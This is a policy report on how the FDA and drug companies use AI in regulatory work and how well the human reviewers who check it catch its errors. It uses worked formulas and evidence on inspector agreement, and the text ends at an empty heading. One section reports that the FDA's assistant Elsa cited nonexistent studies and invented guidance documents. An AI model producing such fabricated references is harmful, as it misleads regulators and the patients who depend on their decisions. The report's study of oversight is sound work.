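# Testing the People Who Check AI in Regulatory Decisions

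## Where does AI enter regulatory decisions, and who checks it?

Drug and device regulation depends on documents. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports of its laboratory work, clinical trials and manufacturing, and FDA scientists read them before the agency decides whether to allow the sale. After approval, the company keeps records of side effects and factory conditions for as long as it sells the product. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the writing, reading and analysis for both companies and the agency. It makes mistakes, and both rely on people to catch them. A regulator can know how accurate an AI model is without knowing how many of its mistakes those people miss.

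Regulatory decisions include more than approvals and refusals. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a non-binding draft guidance for industry, defines "regulatory decision-making" in its fourth footnote. The definition covers the FDA's own determinations, such as those on applications, and actions that companies take to conform with the FDA's authority, such as following good manufacturing practice or meeting post-approval requirements. On this reading, a factory's quality manager who approves a cleaning procedure is taking part in regulatory decision-making, even if nobody at the FDA sees the procedure until an inspector asks for it.

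### Three settings

Companies use AI to produce evidence they submit to regulators. The draft guidance lists models that predict how a drug moves through the body, models that reduce the number of animal studies, software that analyses large sets of patient data to assess trial outcomes, and tools that process side-effect reports once a drug is on sale. In this report, a reviewer is the person who checks an AI output before it informs a regulatory decision. If a model sorts side-effect reports into serious and non-serious and a company physician checks the result, that physician is the reviewer. The FDA also uses "reviewer" as a job title for the scientists who evaluate applications, and they are reviewers in this report's sense when they check something an AI produced. Someone other than the reviewer may sign the new drug application. Section 314.50 of the federal drug regulations requires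 a signature from the applicant, or from an attorney, agent or other authorised official, who need not have looked at the sorted reports.

The FDA's own staff use AI to search, summarise and compare what companies have sent, so the same scientist both uses the tool and checks its output. Acacia Parks, who advises a contract research organisation and does not speak for the agency, told Medical Device Network that a reviewer still has to sign off on whatever the FDA's assistant helps to produce. She did not expect a reviewer to be satisfied with an AI-assisted letter if validation data the reviewer was looking for was missing. A test could show whether reviewers behave as she expects.

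Finally, quality staff at a manufacturer can have a language model draft controlled documents, which a firm may change only through formal approval. These include operating procedures, batch instructions, and reports on production faults. Section 211.100 of the same regulations requires the firm's quality control unit to review and approve written production procedures. That requirement is much older than language models. When a colleague who knew the process wrote the draft, the approver could rely to some extent on that colleague's knowledge, but a model's draft comes without that knowledge.

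The draft guidance covers only some of these settings. It gives sponsors and other outside parties a seven-step framework for showing that a model is credible for a given purpose, but it does not apply to the FDA's internal tools. It also excludes AI that companies use for "operational efficiencies", including internal workflows and the drafting of submissions, so long as the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. That condition is hard to apply to drafting, because whether the use meets it depends partly on how well a person checks the draft. For example, a wrong drying temperature in an AI-drafted procedure affects drug quality only if the person who approves the procedure misses it.

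### Elsa and HALO

The FDA's internal assistant, Elsa (Efficient Language System for Analysis), is the most visible example of a regulator using AI on its own work. The agency launched it on 2 June 2025 for staff from scientific reviewers to investigators. Early uses included summarising adverse events (harms that patients suffer while taking a drug) and generating code for databases, according to Axios in *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025). *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said a scientific reviewer had told him a task of two to three days now took six minutes. It is unclear whether the six minutes include any checking.

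On 6 May 2026 FDA (2026) announced version 4.0 of Elsa, which can generate documents, analyse data, draw charts and search the web through a controlled feature. The agency also introduced HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), a platform that merges more than 40 separate sources of application and submission data. Staff previously had to upload documents into each chat, but the agency has begun connecting Elsa to HALO so that they can query the data directly. The underlying model also changed from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, as Athni (2026) noted in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*. Staff who had learned where the old model tended to make mistakes could not assume that the new one would make the same ones.

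HALO also changes the reviewer's task, because it lets Elsa find documents as well as answer questions about them. One FDA reviewer who spoke to Al-Faruque in 2025 had uploaded test reports to Elsa, questioned it about them and checked the answers, finding two minor mistakes. The reviewer thought Elsa had done well because it was working from documents the reviewer had supplied. Someone who chose the documents knows what a summary should contain. Athni gives the example of an implantable device whose evaluation draws on earlier submissions, clearances of related devices, clinical evidence and a database of adverse events, all of which a reviewer could query at once through HALO. If the search misses a relevant file, the summary may accurately reflect everything retrieved and still be wrong, and the reviewer has to know that the file exists to notice the error.

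According to the law firm Skadden, officials told a food and drug law conference in May 2026 that staff use AI to review literature, organise public comments and help assess from published papers whether substances are toxic. A pilot scheme uses it to select low-risk facilities for shortened, one-day inspections. The officials also acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters and untitled letters (a milder form of notice) about promotional material, although the FDA had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement or external communications.

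How many staff use these tools, and how heavily, is harder to establish. In July 2025 Makary said that staff did not have to use AI, as NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025) relayed from CNN. By the time of Elsa 4.0 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was telling a House committee that more than 90 percent of FDA reviewers used AI tools, a claim that appears in Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. Using a tool to tidy meeting notes and using it to read a toxicology file could both count towards that figure. The number of AI uses that the FDA reports to the government rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center study cited by Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

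In new public documents from 16 November 2026 onward, the FDA calls all of this "super intelligence", or SI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". FDA (2026) explained that the order keeps the existing statutory definition, that older guidance stands as written and that companies have no new duties. The FDA's term now covers even a tool that sorts public comments, whereas "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means AI far more capable than any human.

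### Invented studies and the promise of verification

Within weeks of the launch, staff were reporting that Elsa made things up. According to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, CNN interviewed six current and former FDA employees in July 2025, and three said the tool cited studies that do not exist. Some also found it useful for meeting notes and summaries. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, an FDA reviewer described no longer using Elsa for letters to drug companies that cite FDA guidance, because it invented guidance documents. One invented document was believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. A spokesperson for the health department told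 NOTUS that such models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had responded with guardrails, disclaimers and training.

These accounts come from a few anonymous people and concern an early version of Elsa that ran on a different model. They show that Elsa invented references in 2025, but not how often it did so then or does now. They are also biased evidence of how well people check Elsa's output, because the press could only report the invented studies that somebody caught.

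A false reference is among the easier errors to find, because a search for the document turns up nothing. Skadden recounts that Steven Musser, an FDA official responsible for food research, described a harder one at the May 2026 conference. An AI tool might report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without weighing the quality of the studies. Every citation in such a summary could be genuine. If the three papers were the careful ones, a reviewer would have to read a fair number of the originals to find out, and the tool is largely meant to spare staff that work. Officials at the conference estimated that staff used to spend about half their time just gathering information.

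The FDA relies on human checks to address all these risks. It announced in May 2026 that "human subject matter experts verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Al-Faruque reports that Elsa's screens in 2025 carried disclaimers that the tool is not a decision maker, that human experts must make all regulatory decisions, and that users should verify its responses. The announcement and the disclaimers make staff responsible for checking, but neither gives figures for how often staff check or how many errors they find. Elsa has also begun to draw on HALO, so "all inputs" could now include a great many documents.

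Checking AI output takes people and time. "Anything that you don’t have time to double-check is unreliable," one employee told CNN. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some in May. Athni warns that such sudden cuts could leave the agency unable to verify its AI's output consistently. In November 2026 the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). The cuts largely spared the review teams, according to Medical Device Network. Parks saw the gap among the specialists whom reviewers consult on matters outside their own field. Without these specialists, reviewers are poorly placed to catch AI errors on such matters.

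### What the FDA has measured

Officials at the conference said that AI-assisted redaction, which blacks out confidential commercial information before the FDA releases records under the Freedom of Information Act, had reached an accuracy of 98%. It is unclear from Skadden's account what the officials counted. The figure could be the share of all passages the tool handled correctly or the share of confidential passages it found. By the first measure, if 2% of passages are confidential, a tool that blacks out nothing would be about 98% accurate. The kind of mistake also matters, because a missed passage reveals a company's secret while an unnecessary redaction withholds something the public could have read. Nor is it clear whether 98% describes the tool's draft or the file after a lawyer has reviewed it. A figure for the draft would not measure the lawyer's work at all, and one for the finished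 file would not show how much of the accuracy was due to the lawyer rather than the tool.

The agency also has an automated framework, REN Bench, that tests the outputs of language models against the FDA's own datasets. Skadden describes this as model-only validation, which compares an AI's outputs with a reference and does not involve the people who will use them. REN Bench could show that Elsa gets one summary in twenty wrong, for example, but not what reviewers do with those summaries.

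There appears to be no published test by the FDA, the Government Accountability Office (the auditor that works for Congress) or the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) of how often FDA staff catch Elsa's errors. HHS OIG's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a related project announced on 2 July, will examine whether the department has set up AI governance in line with federal and departmental requirements. The auditors could find every policy in place even if no one has measured how well reviewers perform.

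It is not obvious who at the FDA would commission such a test. Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all left by late July 2026. Tala Fakhouri, listed in the 2025 draft guidance as its contact in the FDA's drug centre, told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance of agency-wide AI efforts were now unclear. In November the FDA announced two councils to oversee its use of AI, one for external policy and one for internal operations, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026).

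### Four outcomes of a review

A test of reviewers would have to record whether each AI output was right and what the reviewer did with it. Together, these two facts give four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts the output | Reviewer changes or rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Correct acceptance: a sound summary goes into the file | False override: the reviewer replaces a sound summary with a worse one |
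| **AI output is wrong** | Missed error: an invented guidance document goes out in a letter | Caught error: the reviewer looks for the document, finds that it does not exist and corrects the letter |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects. A reviewer who senses a problem but substitutes another wrong answer has not corrected anything, so that case counts as a miss. The false override rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects. What remains wrong after the review is the residual error. If *e* is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate, then

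residual error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Invented figures show why both rates matter. Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 statements, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer with a detection rate of 60% corrects 30 of them and leaves 20. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct statements, that adds 19 errors, for a total of 39, down from 50. At a false override rate of 4%, the reviewer adds 38 errors, for a total of 58, so the review makes the document worse even though the reviewer caught most of the AI's mistakes. The more accurate the AI, the lower the false override rate must be for review to help, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct statements to spoil.

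Oversight competence is the ability to recognise and correct wrong AI outputs while leaving right ones alone, in real working conditions. Those conditions matter because a scientist who finds every error when there is plenty of time may find far fewer with a deadline and forty summaries to get through. Reviewer reliability is how consistently reviewers reach the same judgement on the same material, between people and over time. Reviewers can be reliable without being competent, since two who both accept the same invented guidance document agree perfectly. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, can produce this kind of agreement when reviewers all defer to the same tool.

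Sorting real reviews into the four outcomes requires a reference standard, which is the answer that scorers treat as correct. This is simple to set for an invented citation, because scorers can check whether the document exists. It is much harder for a summary of 103 toxicology papers, because someone has to decide how much weight the three dissenting studies deserved, and experts may disagree about that even when no AI is involved.

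## What does validating the model show, and what does it leave out?

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance sets out how a company should validate an AI model that it uses to produce evidence about a drug. The company collects evidence to establish the model's credibility, by which the agency means trust in how the model performs in a particular context of use. That context is the model's specific role and scope in answering a stated regulatory question. A model can therefore be credible for one job and not another. For example, a model that is good enough to decide which side-effect reports a physician reads first may not be good enough to decide which reports no physician reads.

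### The seven steps

The FDA follows two invented products through the first three steps. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials stayed as an inpatient for 24 hours of observation after a dose. Its sponsor (the company responsible for the trial) wants to use an AI model to predict who is at low risk and can go home. Drug B is an injectable sold in vials, and its manufacturer wants to use an AI camera system to check how full each vial is.

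In Step 1, the sponsor states the question the model will help answer, such as which participants do not need to stay. In Step 2, the sponsor describes the context of use, including what the model will do, how its outputs will be used and whether other evidence will also inform the answer. Drug A's sponsor would rely on the model alone, while Drug B's manufacturer would also measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before releasing the batch.

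Step 3 combines two ratings into what the FDA calls model risk. Model influence is how much the decision relies on the AI's output relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do. Drug A's model rates high on both, because its output alone determines where a participant spends the night and a mistake could be fatal. Its model risk is therefore high. The consequence is also high for Drug B, since a wrong volume can lead to medication errors. But the batch measurements reduce the model's influence to low, so the FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

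The rating affects how much evidence the sponsor has to produce. In Step 4 the sponsor plans how to establish the model's credibility, and the FDA wants the plan to match the model's risk. The FDA may ask for very little about the design, data and training of some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model it may ask for everything on its list and more. The sponsor also plans a test on data that the developers did not use to build the model. Typical results are sensitivity (the share of true cases the model finds) and specificity (the share of other cases it correctly leaves out), each with a confidence interval.

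In Step 5 the sponsor carries out the plan, and in Step 6 it reports the results and any departures from the plan. Step 7 is the decision on whether the model is adequate. If it is not, the sponsor can add other kinds of evidence so that the model has less influence, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls to reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the context of use.

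The ideas behind the first three steps come from ASME V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for physics-based computer models of medical devices. For those models, the other evidence is often a physical test, such as loading an implant until it breaks, and engineers have established ways to state how accurate such a test is. Drug B fits this pattern well, but a reviewer who reads an AI's output and decides whether to believe it fits less well.

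*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026), a review of the rules on AI in health economics, reports that the guidance was still a draft in September 2026. The comment period had closed on 7 April 2025.

### What the FDA asks about people

Steps 2 to 5 contain one direct request about human review, in the part of Step 4 on evaluating the model. If the context of use involves a "human in the loop" (a person who takes part in the decision alongside the AI), the sponsor should "ensure that the evaluation methods consider the performance of the human-AI team" and not just the model in isolation. Team performance is the accuracy of the final decision when a person works with the AI, so validating only the model could not satisfy this request.

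The FDA gives this only one sentence in the draft, however, and does not explain how many reviewers a sponsor should test, whether to test them under a normal workload, or what detection rate would be good enough. The measures it lists next are for evaluating "the model", although several would work just as well for evaluating a team's final decisions.

The other steps are less relevant to human review. A careful answer to Step 2 should reveal whether a person checks the outputs, but the FDA's examples of other information to declare are animal and clinical studies. In Step 3 the FDA mentions human expertise and judgement, but as something that sponsors and the agency need in order to rate the risk. In a footnote to that step, it notes that some risk management tools also count detectability, the ability to detect a harm, but it did not make this a third factor in its own rating. If it had,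 sponsors who relied on human review would have had to estimate something close to a detection rate. Step 5 covers only carrying out the plan and discussing it with the agency beforehand.

After the seven steps, the FDA asks companies to keep monitoring a model's performance and to decide in advance what would trigger a retest. It does not ask them to do the same for reviewers, whose performance could also change as experienced staff leave or workloads grow.

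### When review lowers the evidence required

A sponsor could use human review to argue for a lower influence rating. For example, if a company physician checks how a model has sorted side-effect reports, the sponsor could argue that the model has low influence because the physician makes the decision and the model's output is only advice. The consequence of missing a serious report would still be high. If the FDA accepted the argument, the model risk would be medium, as it was for Drug B, instead of high.

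The company would then have to provide less evidence, and this could include evidence about the physician, because the request for human-AI team performance is on a list that sponsors should follow "commensurate with model risk". An untested belief that the physician catches the model's errors would therefore have weakened the case for testing that belief.

The FDA neither endorses this argument in the draft nor rules it out. It defines influence by comparing the AI's evidence with other evidence, and a physician who only rereads the AI's output may add no new evidence. But in Step 7 it allows a sponsor to respond to weak credibility with "appropriate controls", which could easily include human review.

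Drug B's batch measurements are a better reason to lower the rating than the physician would be. Whoever measures the volume does not need to know what the camera concluded, whereas the physician sees the AI's label and may rely on it. The sampling could reveal that the camera was wrong about a whole batch, but it would seldom reveal that the camera missed an occasional underfilled vial. If one vial in 1,000 were underfilled, a random sample of 50 would include an underfilled vial only about 5% of the time.

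PhRMA, the trade body for large drug companies in the United States, asked the FDA to clarify how human-in-the-loop mitigation affects the risk assessment, according to Baser, who considers PhRMA's questions a fair summary of what the framework does not yet answer. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA’s AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* that PhRMA also wanted the FDA to distinguish between models with different levels of autonomy and to explain how it would evaluate systems that interact with users. The biotechnology trade group BIO raised a similar question about an FDA pilot of AI in early-phase trials, asking how the agency would tell human-in-the-loop support from autonomous decisions, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early phase clinical trials*. The answer affects costs, because a company can avoid some testing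 if naming a reviewer is enough to lower the risk rating, but needs a study of people if it has to show that the review is effective.

In the same round of comments, the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy pointed out that the FDA's examples concern risk to patients, not to the information behind a regulatory decision. An AI summary that misreports a study could mislead the FDA without directly harming anyone, and it is unclear how a sponsor should rate that consequence.

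*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) also matches oversight to risk, recommending closer human involvement for riskier AI and lighter supervision for low-risk AI. One of its low-risk examples is a system that processes most non-serious side-effect reports from trials by itself and flags those it cannot handle, including any it classes as possibly serious. If the model confidently labelled a serious report as non-serious, it would not flag the report, and the reviewer could not catch the error without some other check. The paper also calls for rigorous training and regular reviews of the people responsible for oversight, but these would not help a reviewer correct a report they never see.

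### Assessing AI like a clinician

In a discussion paper released on 18 August, the FDA's device centre floated a different way to validate generative AI, the kind that produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests (FDA, 2026). The paper starts from the premise that nobody can test every input a generative AI device might receive, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Medical schools and licensing boards have the same problem with doctors, so they examine a doctor's competence broadly and then watch the doctor practise under supervision. The centre is exploring a version of this for devices.

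The first stage, benchmarking, would be a non-clinical assessment of a device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and ability to handle unfamiliar cases. The second, clinical confirmation, would gather evidence that the device works in real or realistic conditions. The options range from running it on past patient data, to running it alongside normal care without acting on its outputs ("shadow deployment"), to a randomised trial. Sponsors would choose based on the device's risk.

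Some of these options would reveal more about reviewers than others. A randomised trial in which clinicians used the device, and researchers scored the clinicians' final decisions, would measure team performance. Neither a test on past patient data nor shadow deployment would show whether clinicians catch the device's errors. Yet the centre would treat a function that acts under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that acts alone. The supervising clinician could again count towards the risk assessment without being tested, while the device would be given something like a medical exam.

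The centre recognises that people differ in their ability to spot errors. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that devices that address patients directly may need tighter controls because patients have less expertise to recognise a wrong output. The same reasoning would apply, less strongly, to a clinician working outside their specialty. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance and proposes no change of policy, and the agency took comments until 19 October 2026.

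### How much a better model helps

The formula for residual error, *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, shows what a sponsor misses by measuring only the model. Correcting the AI's mistakes lowers its error rate *e* by *ed*, where *d* is the detection rate, and false overrides at rate *f* add (1 − *e*)*f*. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*

Validating only the model gives *e* but not the other two values. The table applies the formula to 1,000 outputs, using invented rates and keeping the false override rate at 1% throughout.

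| AI error rate (*e*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Wrong before review | AI errors that survive review | Right outputs the reviewer spoils | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| 2% | 60% | 20 | 8 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 2% | 30% | 20 | 14 | 9.8 | 23.8 |

In the second row, the developers have improved the model and the reviewer performs as before, so the final document has about 12 fewer errors than in the first row. In the third row, the reviewer has become less alert, which is plausible because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. This removes half the benefit of the better model. The document is also worse than it would have been without any review, since the reviewer corrects 6 errors and introduces almost 10. A validation report on the model would give the same 2% for the second and third rows.

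When a model improves, the detection rate could fall even if reviewers work just as hard. Developers may find it easier to stop a model inventing references than to stop it misjudging the quality of studies. If so, the errors that remain in the better model will be the ones reviewers find hardest to see, and a detection rate measured on the old model will be too high for the new one.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. If each AI error the reviewer corrects would have done *w* times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduces, review is worthwhile when *w* × *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. In the third row, that happens when *w* exceeds about 1.6. A physician who catches a few serious side-effect reports but wrongly upgrades some trivial ones may well do more good than harm. To know this, the company needs *d* and *f* for each kind of error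 as well as overall.

### Equal accuracy, unequal amounts of review

Models with almost the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of human work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Scale AI, compared 16 AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) on 750 clinical audit questions. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Under the researchers' policy, the system accepted a verdict if the agent's confidence reached a threshold and otherwise sent it to a clinician. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

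Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. A clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts, but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, for the agent and clinician together to qualify at a target of 76%. In a company with 10,000 cases a year, GPT-5.4 would therefore require 960 more reviews than Sonnet 5, despite being slightly more accurate. The amount of review depends not only on accuracy but also on whether an agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If it does, a clinician who sees only the low-confidence verdicts sees most of the errors.

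These figures are evidence only about the agents, because no clinician reviewed the verdicts that fell below the threshold. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians' review would be right 90% of the time, and they describe every result as conditional on that assumption. If the true figure were 80%, expected accuracy would fall by 3.9 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points with Sonnet 5. Those are large drops, since the target is only about three points above what the agents achieve alone.

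The 90% standard is not easy to meet either. If 40% of the verdicts sent for review were wrong and clinicians overrode 2% of the right ones, they would have to detect and correct 78% of the wrong ones to reach 90%.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that reviewers are always right, with a detection rate (*d*) of 100% and a false override rate (*f*) of zero. The paper describes this as a deliberate simplification for studying how the review budget and the threshold interact, and calls the extension to imperfect reviewers straightforward. The algebra is straightforward, but someone still has to obtain realistic values for *d* and *f*. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) similarly criticizes the field for concentrating on model accuracy rather than on whether people and AI are ready to work together safely.

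### The case for model validation

One advantage of model validation over testing people is that it can be repeated. When the FDA replaced the model behind Elsa, it could in principle have run the old and new models on the same documents and compared the scores. A reviewer retested on the same documents will remember some of them, and may be tired or unusually careful on the day of the test.

Validating the model also takes less work than testing the clinicians who check it. Chatrath and colleagues collected 12,000 verdicts and could test any number of thresholds on the saved results. At ten minutes each, 12,000 clinician reviews would take 2,000 hours, and changing how the verdicts are presented to the clinicians might require repeating them.

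Validating the model is necessary because a team's final accuracy is hard to interpret without the model's own error rate. A good result could come from an alert reviewer or from a model that made few errors. Validation also produces a set of outputs that testers know to be wrong, which they need for a study of reviewers. If the model is wrong in 40% of cases, the company can put off that study until it has fixed the model.

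In some cases, model validation may be sufficient. If a model's error rate would be acceptable with nobody checking it, the company does not have to claim credit for review, although it should still make sure that reviewers do not make good outputs worse. A company that does claim credit, by asking for a lower influence rating because a physician checks the results, is relying on particular values of *d* and *f* and should show what they are. To set the standard for reviewers, a drug company could follow Chatrath and colleagues, who use the model's results to calculate the lowest success rate in human review at which a system would still qualify. The company could calculate this rate before launch and then test whether its own reviewers reach it.

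## How consistent are expert reviewers before AI is involved?

To test whether its reviewers reach a required success rate, a company usually has to compare their answers with the judgement of other experts. If experts disagree even without AI, a reviewer's score will depend partly on who set the answers. Most of the regulatory evidence on expert disagreement is about people who inspect factories and clinical trials or decide on applications. They were not checking AI outputs, but their work calls for similar judgement.

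### Agreement and accuracy

Reviewer reliability consists of agreement between reviewers and each reviewer's consistency over time. Neither guarantees accuracy against the reference standard, since reviewers can agree on a wrong answer or repeat one.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of dossiers (the files that support an application) on which two reviewers agree, but it can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 dossiers and each flags 10 as seriously faulty, with 5 flagged by both. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, or 90% in all. But two people who each flagged 10 dossiers at random would agree on 82% on average, because both would flag a given dossier 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

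Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each reviewer had flagged 50 dossiers, 45 of them the same, they would still have agreed on 90%, but chance agreement would have been only 50% and kappa would have been 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on how often reviewers flag something as well as on how alike their judgements are, so it is hard to compare across sets of files.

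The formula contains no reference standard, so kappa cannot show who is right. In the original example, kappa is 0.44 whichever dossiers are really faulty:

| Dossiers that are really faulty | Share of faulty dossiers each reviewer finds | Sound dossiers each reviewer wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 5 that both flagged | 100% | 5 |
| All 15 that either flagged | 67% | 0 |
| Those 15 and 10 that neither flagged | 40% | 0 |
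| Only 10 that neither flagged | 0% | 10 |

Disagreement between reviewers puts an upper limit on their average accuracy. The two reviewers gave opposite answers on 10 of the 100 dossiers, so one of them was wrong about each of those 10, and their average accuracy cannot exceed 95%. It could be lower, because both could be wrong about some of the 90 dossiers on which they agreed.

### Differences between FDA inspectors

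The most detailed evidence about individual FDA staff comes from inspections of drug factories. *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a 2007 draft by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, covers 14,162 inspections of 3,753 plants by 783 investigators (the FDA's title for its inspectors) between 1990 and 2003. They studied how often an inspection ended in "official action indicated", the most severe of three outcomes, which means the FDA will recommend sanctions.

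Their statistical model controlled for what each plant made, how complex its operations were, how long ago the FDA had last inspected it, and the result. About 18% of the investigators they could assess individually still differed significantly from the average investigator. Inspections by this group were on average 17 percentage points more likely to end in official action, and for the most extreme investigator the difference was 44 points. The published version of the study, *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, 2011), also found considerable variation and linked part of it to training and experience.

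Some of the difference could still come from the plants, because the study did not have two investigators independently inspect the same plant at the same time. However, the FDA tries to vary which investigators visit which plants, and substantial variation remained after the researchers accounted for how investigators and plants were matched. Investigators also do not determine the outcome alone, since colleagues may join the inspection and other FDA offices decide what action to take on major violations.

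The study also had no reference standard for the true condition of each plant, so the investigator with the 44-point effect might have been either too harsh or unusually good at finding real faults. Official action was more likely at American plants than at foreign ones. Foreign plants may have complied better or, as the researchers suspect, FDA investigators may have known less about them.

### The same inspector over time

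A tester could check whether a reviewer is consistent over time by slipping the same file into their work twice, some months apart. No published study appears to have tested FDA staff this way, but the factory inspections offer indirect evidence. Macher and colleagues estimated that an investigator with 10 inspections in the previous 12 months was 20 percentage points more likely to reach official action than one with 5. Inspections from the year before that generally made no difference, perhaps because investigators forget. The model had a separate term for each of the busier investigators, so this result partly compares the same people at different times.

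Inspectors may become less attentive as they get to know a site. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that a new inspector of a Florida restaurant reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, even after allowing for how strict each inspector was. Jin and Lee think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention the first time they see a place.

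Later recalls are closer to a reference standard than a count of violations is. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA* describes a study of medical device makers in which a firm's recall hazard, roughly its chance of a recall at any given time, rose by 21% when the same FDA investigator inspected it a second time and was up 57% after a third visit. This could be because investigators miss problems at firms they know, or because the FDA tends to send the same investigator back to firms already in trouble. Some recalls also have causes that no inspection would find.

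### When two agencies examine the same thing

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) sometimes inspect the same clinical trial, so their findings can be compared at the same sites. *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings* (Sellers, Mihaescu and colleagues, 2022) compared both agencies' findings at 26 sites where doctors ran trials and at 23 sponsors or their contractors. Of the places where at least one agency found a problem in a given area, the share where both did (the concordance rate) ranged from 43% to 89% across areas.

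The researchers did not report kappa, but their counts for the 26 trial sites are enough to calculate it.

| Area | Both found a problem | FDA only | EMA only | Neither | Concordance rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the trial protocol | 22 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.34 |
| Documentation | 17 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 68% | 0.14 |
| Protection of participants | 11 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 58% | 0.37 |
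| Handling of the study drug | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 43% | −0.04 |

The agencies agreed much more often on the protocol than on the protection of participants, but the kappas for the two areas are about the same. Both agencies found protocol problems at almost every site, so they would often have agreed by chance. On the study drug, they agreed no more often than chance would predict. With only 26 sites, all four kappas are imprecise. They may also overstate agreement, because the agencies count as agreeing even if they found quite different problems in the same area.

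Little of this variation can be attributed to individual inspectors. Every disagreement about documentation was a problem that only the EMA reported, largely because the agencies' rules and reporting practices differ. The agencies may also have read different records, sent different numbers of inspectors or spent different amounts of time. The counts would exclude any problem that both agencies missed.

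The agencies agree more closely on whether to approve a drug. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) examined 107 applications that both agencies decided between 2014 and 2016. The agencies agreed on 91% of initial decisions and on 98% after resubmissions and re-examinations, according to a commentary by Paquet. RAPS reports that the FDA initially declined eight drugs that the EMA approved, and that the EMA initially declined one that the FDA approved. In the end, the agencies still disagreed on two drugs, corifollitropin alfa and ataluren, which only the EMA had approved. According to the EMA, the agencies differed most often because they drew different conclusions about efficacy, and next most often because companies had sent them different clinical data.

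Chance could account for much of the 91%. Two agencies that each approved 90% of applications at random would agree on 82%. The figures also compare agencies' final decisions, which may hide disagreement among their staff. Agencies can also reach the same decision after analysing the evidence differently. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that the EMA approved after the FDA had approved them through an expedited programme. In 19 of 28 cases, the EMA relied on the same main trials but differed from the FDA in at least one part of the analysis. A reviewer checking an AI summary would have to judge that analysis as well as the conclusion.

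### Whose judgement is the reference standard?

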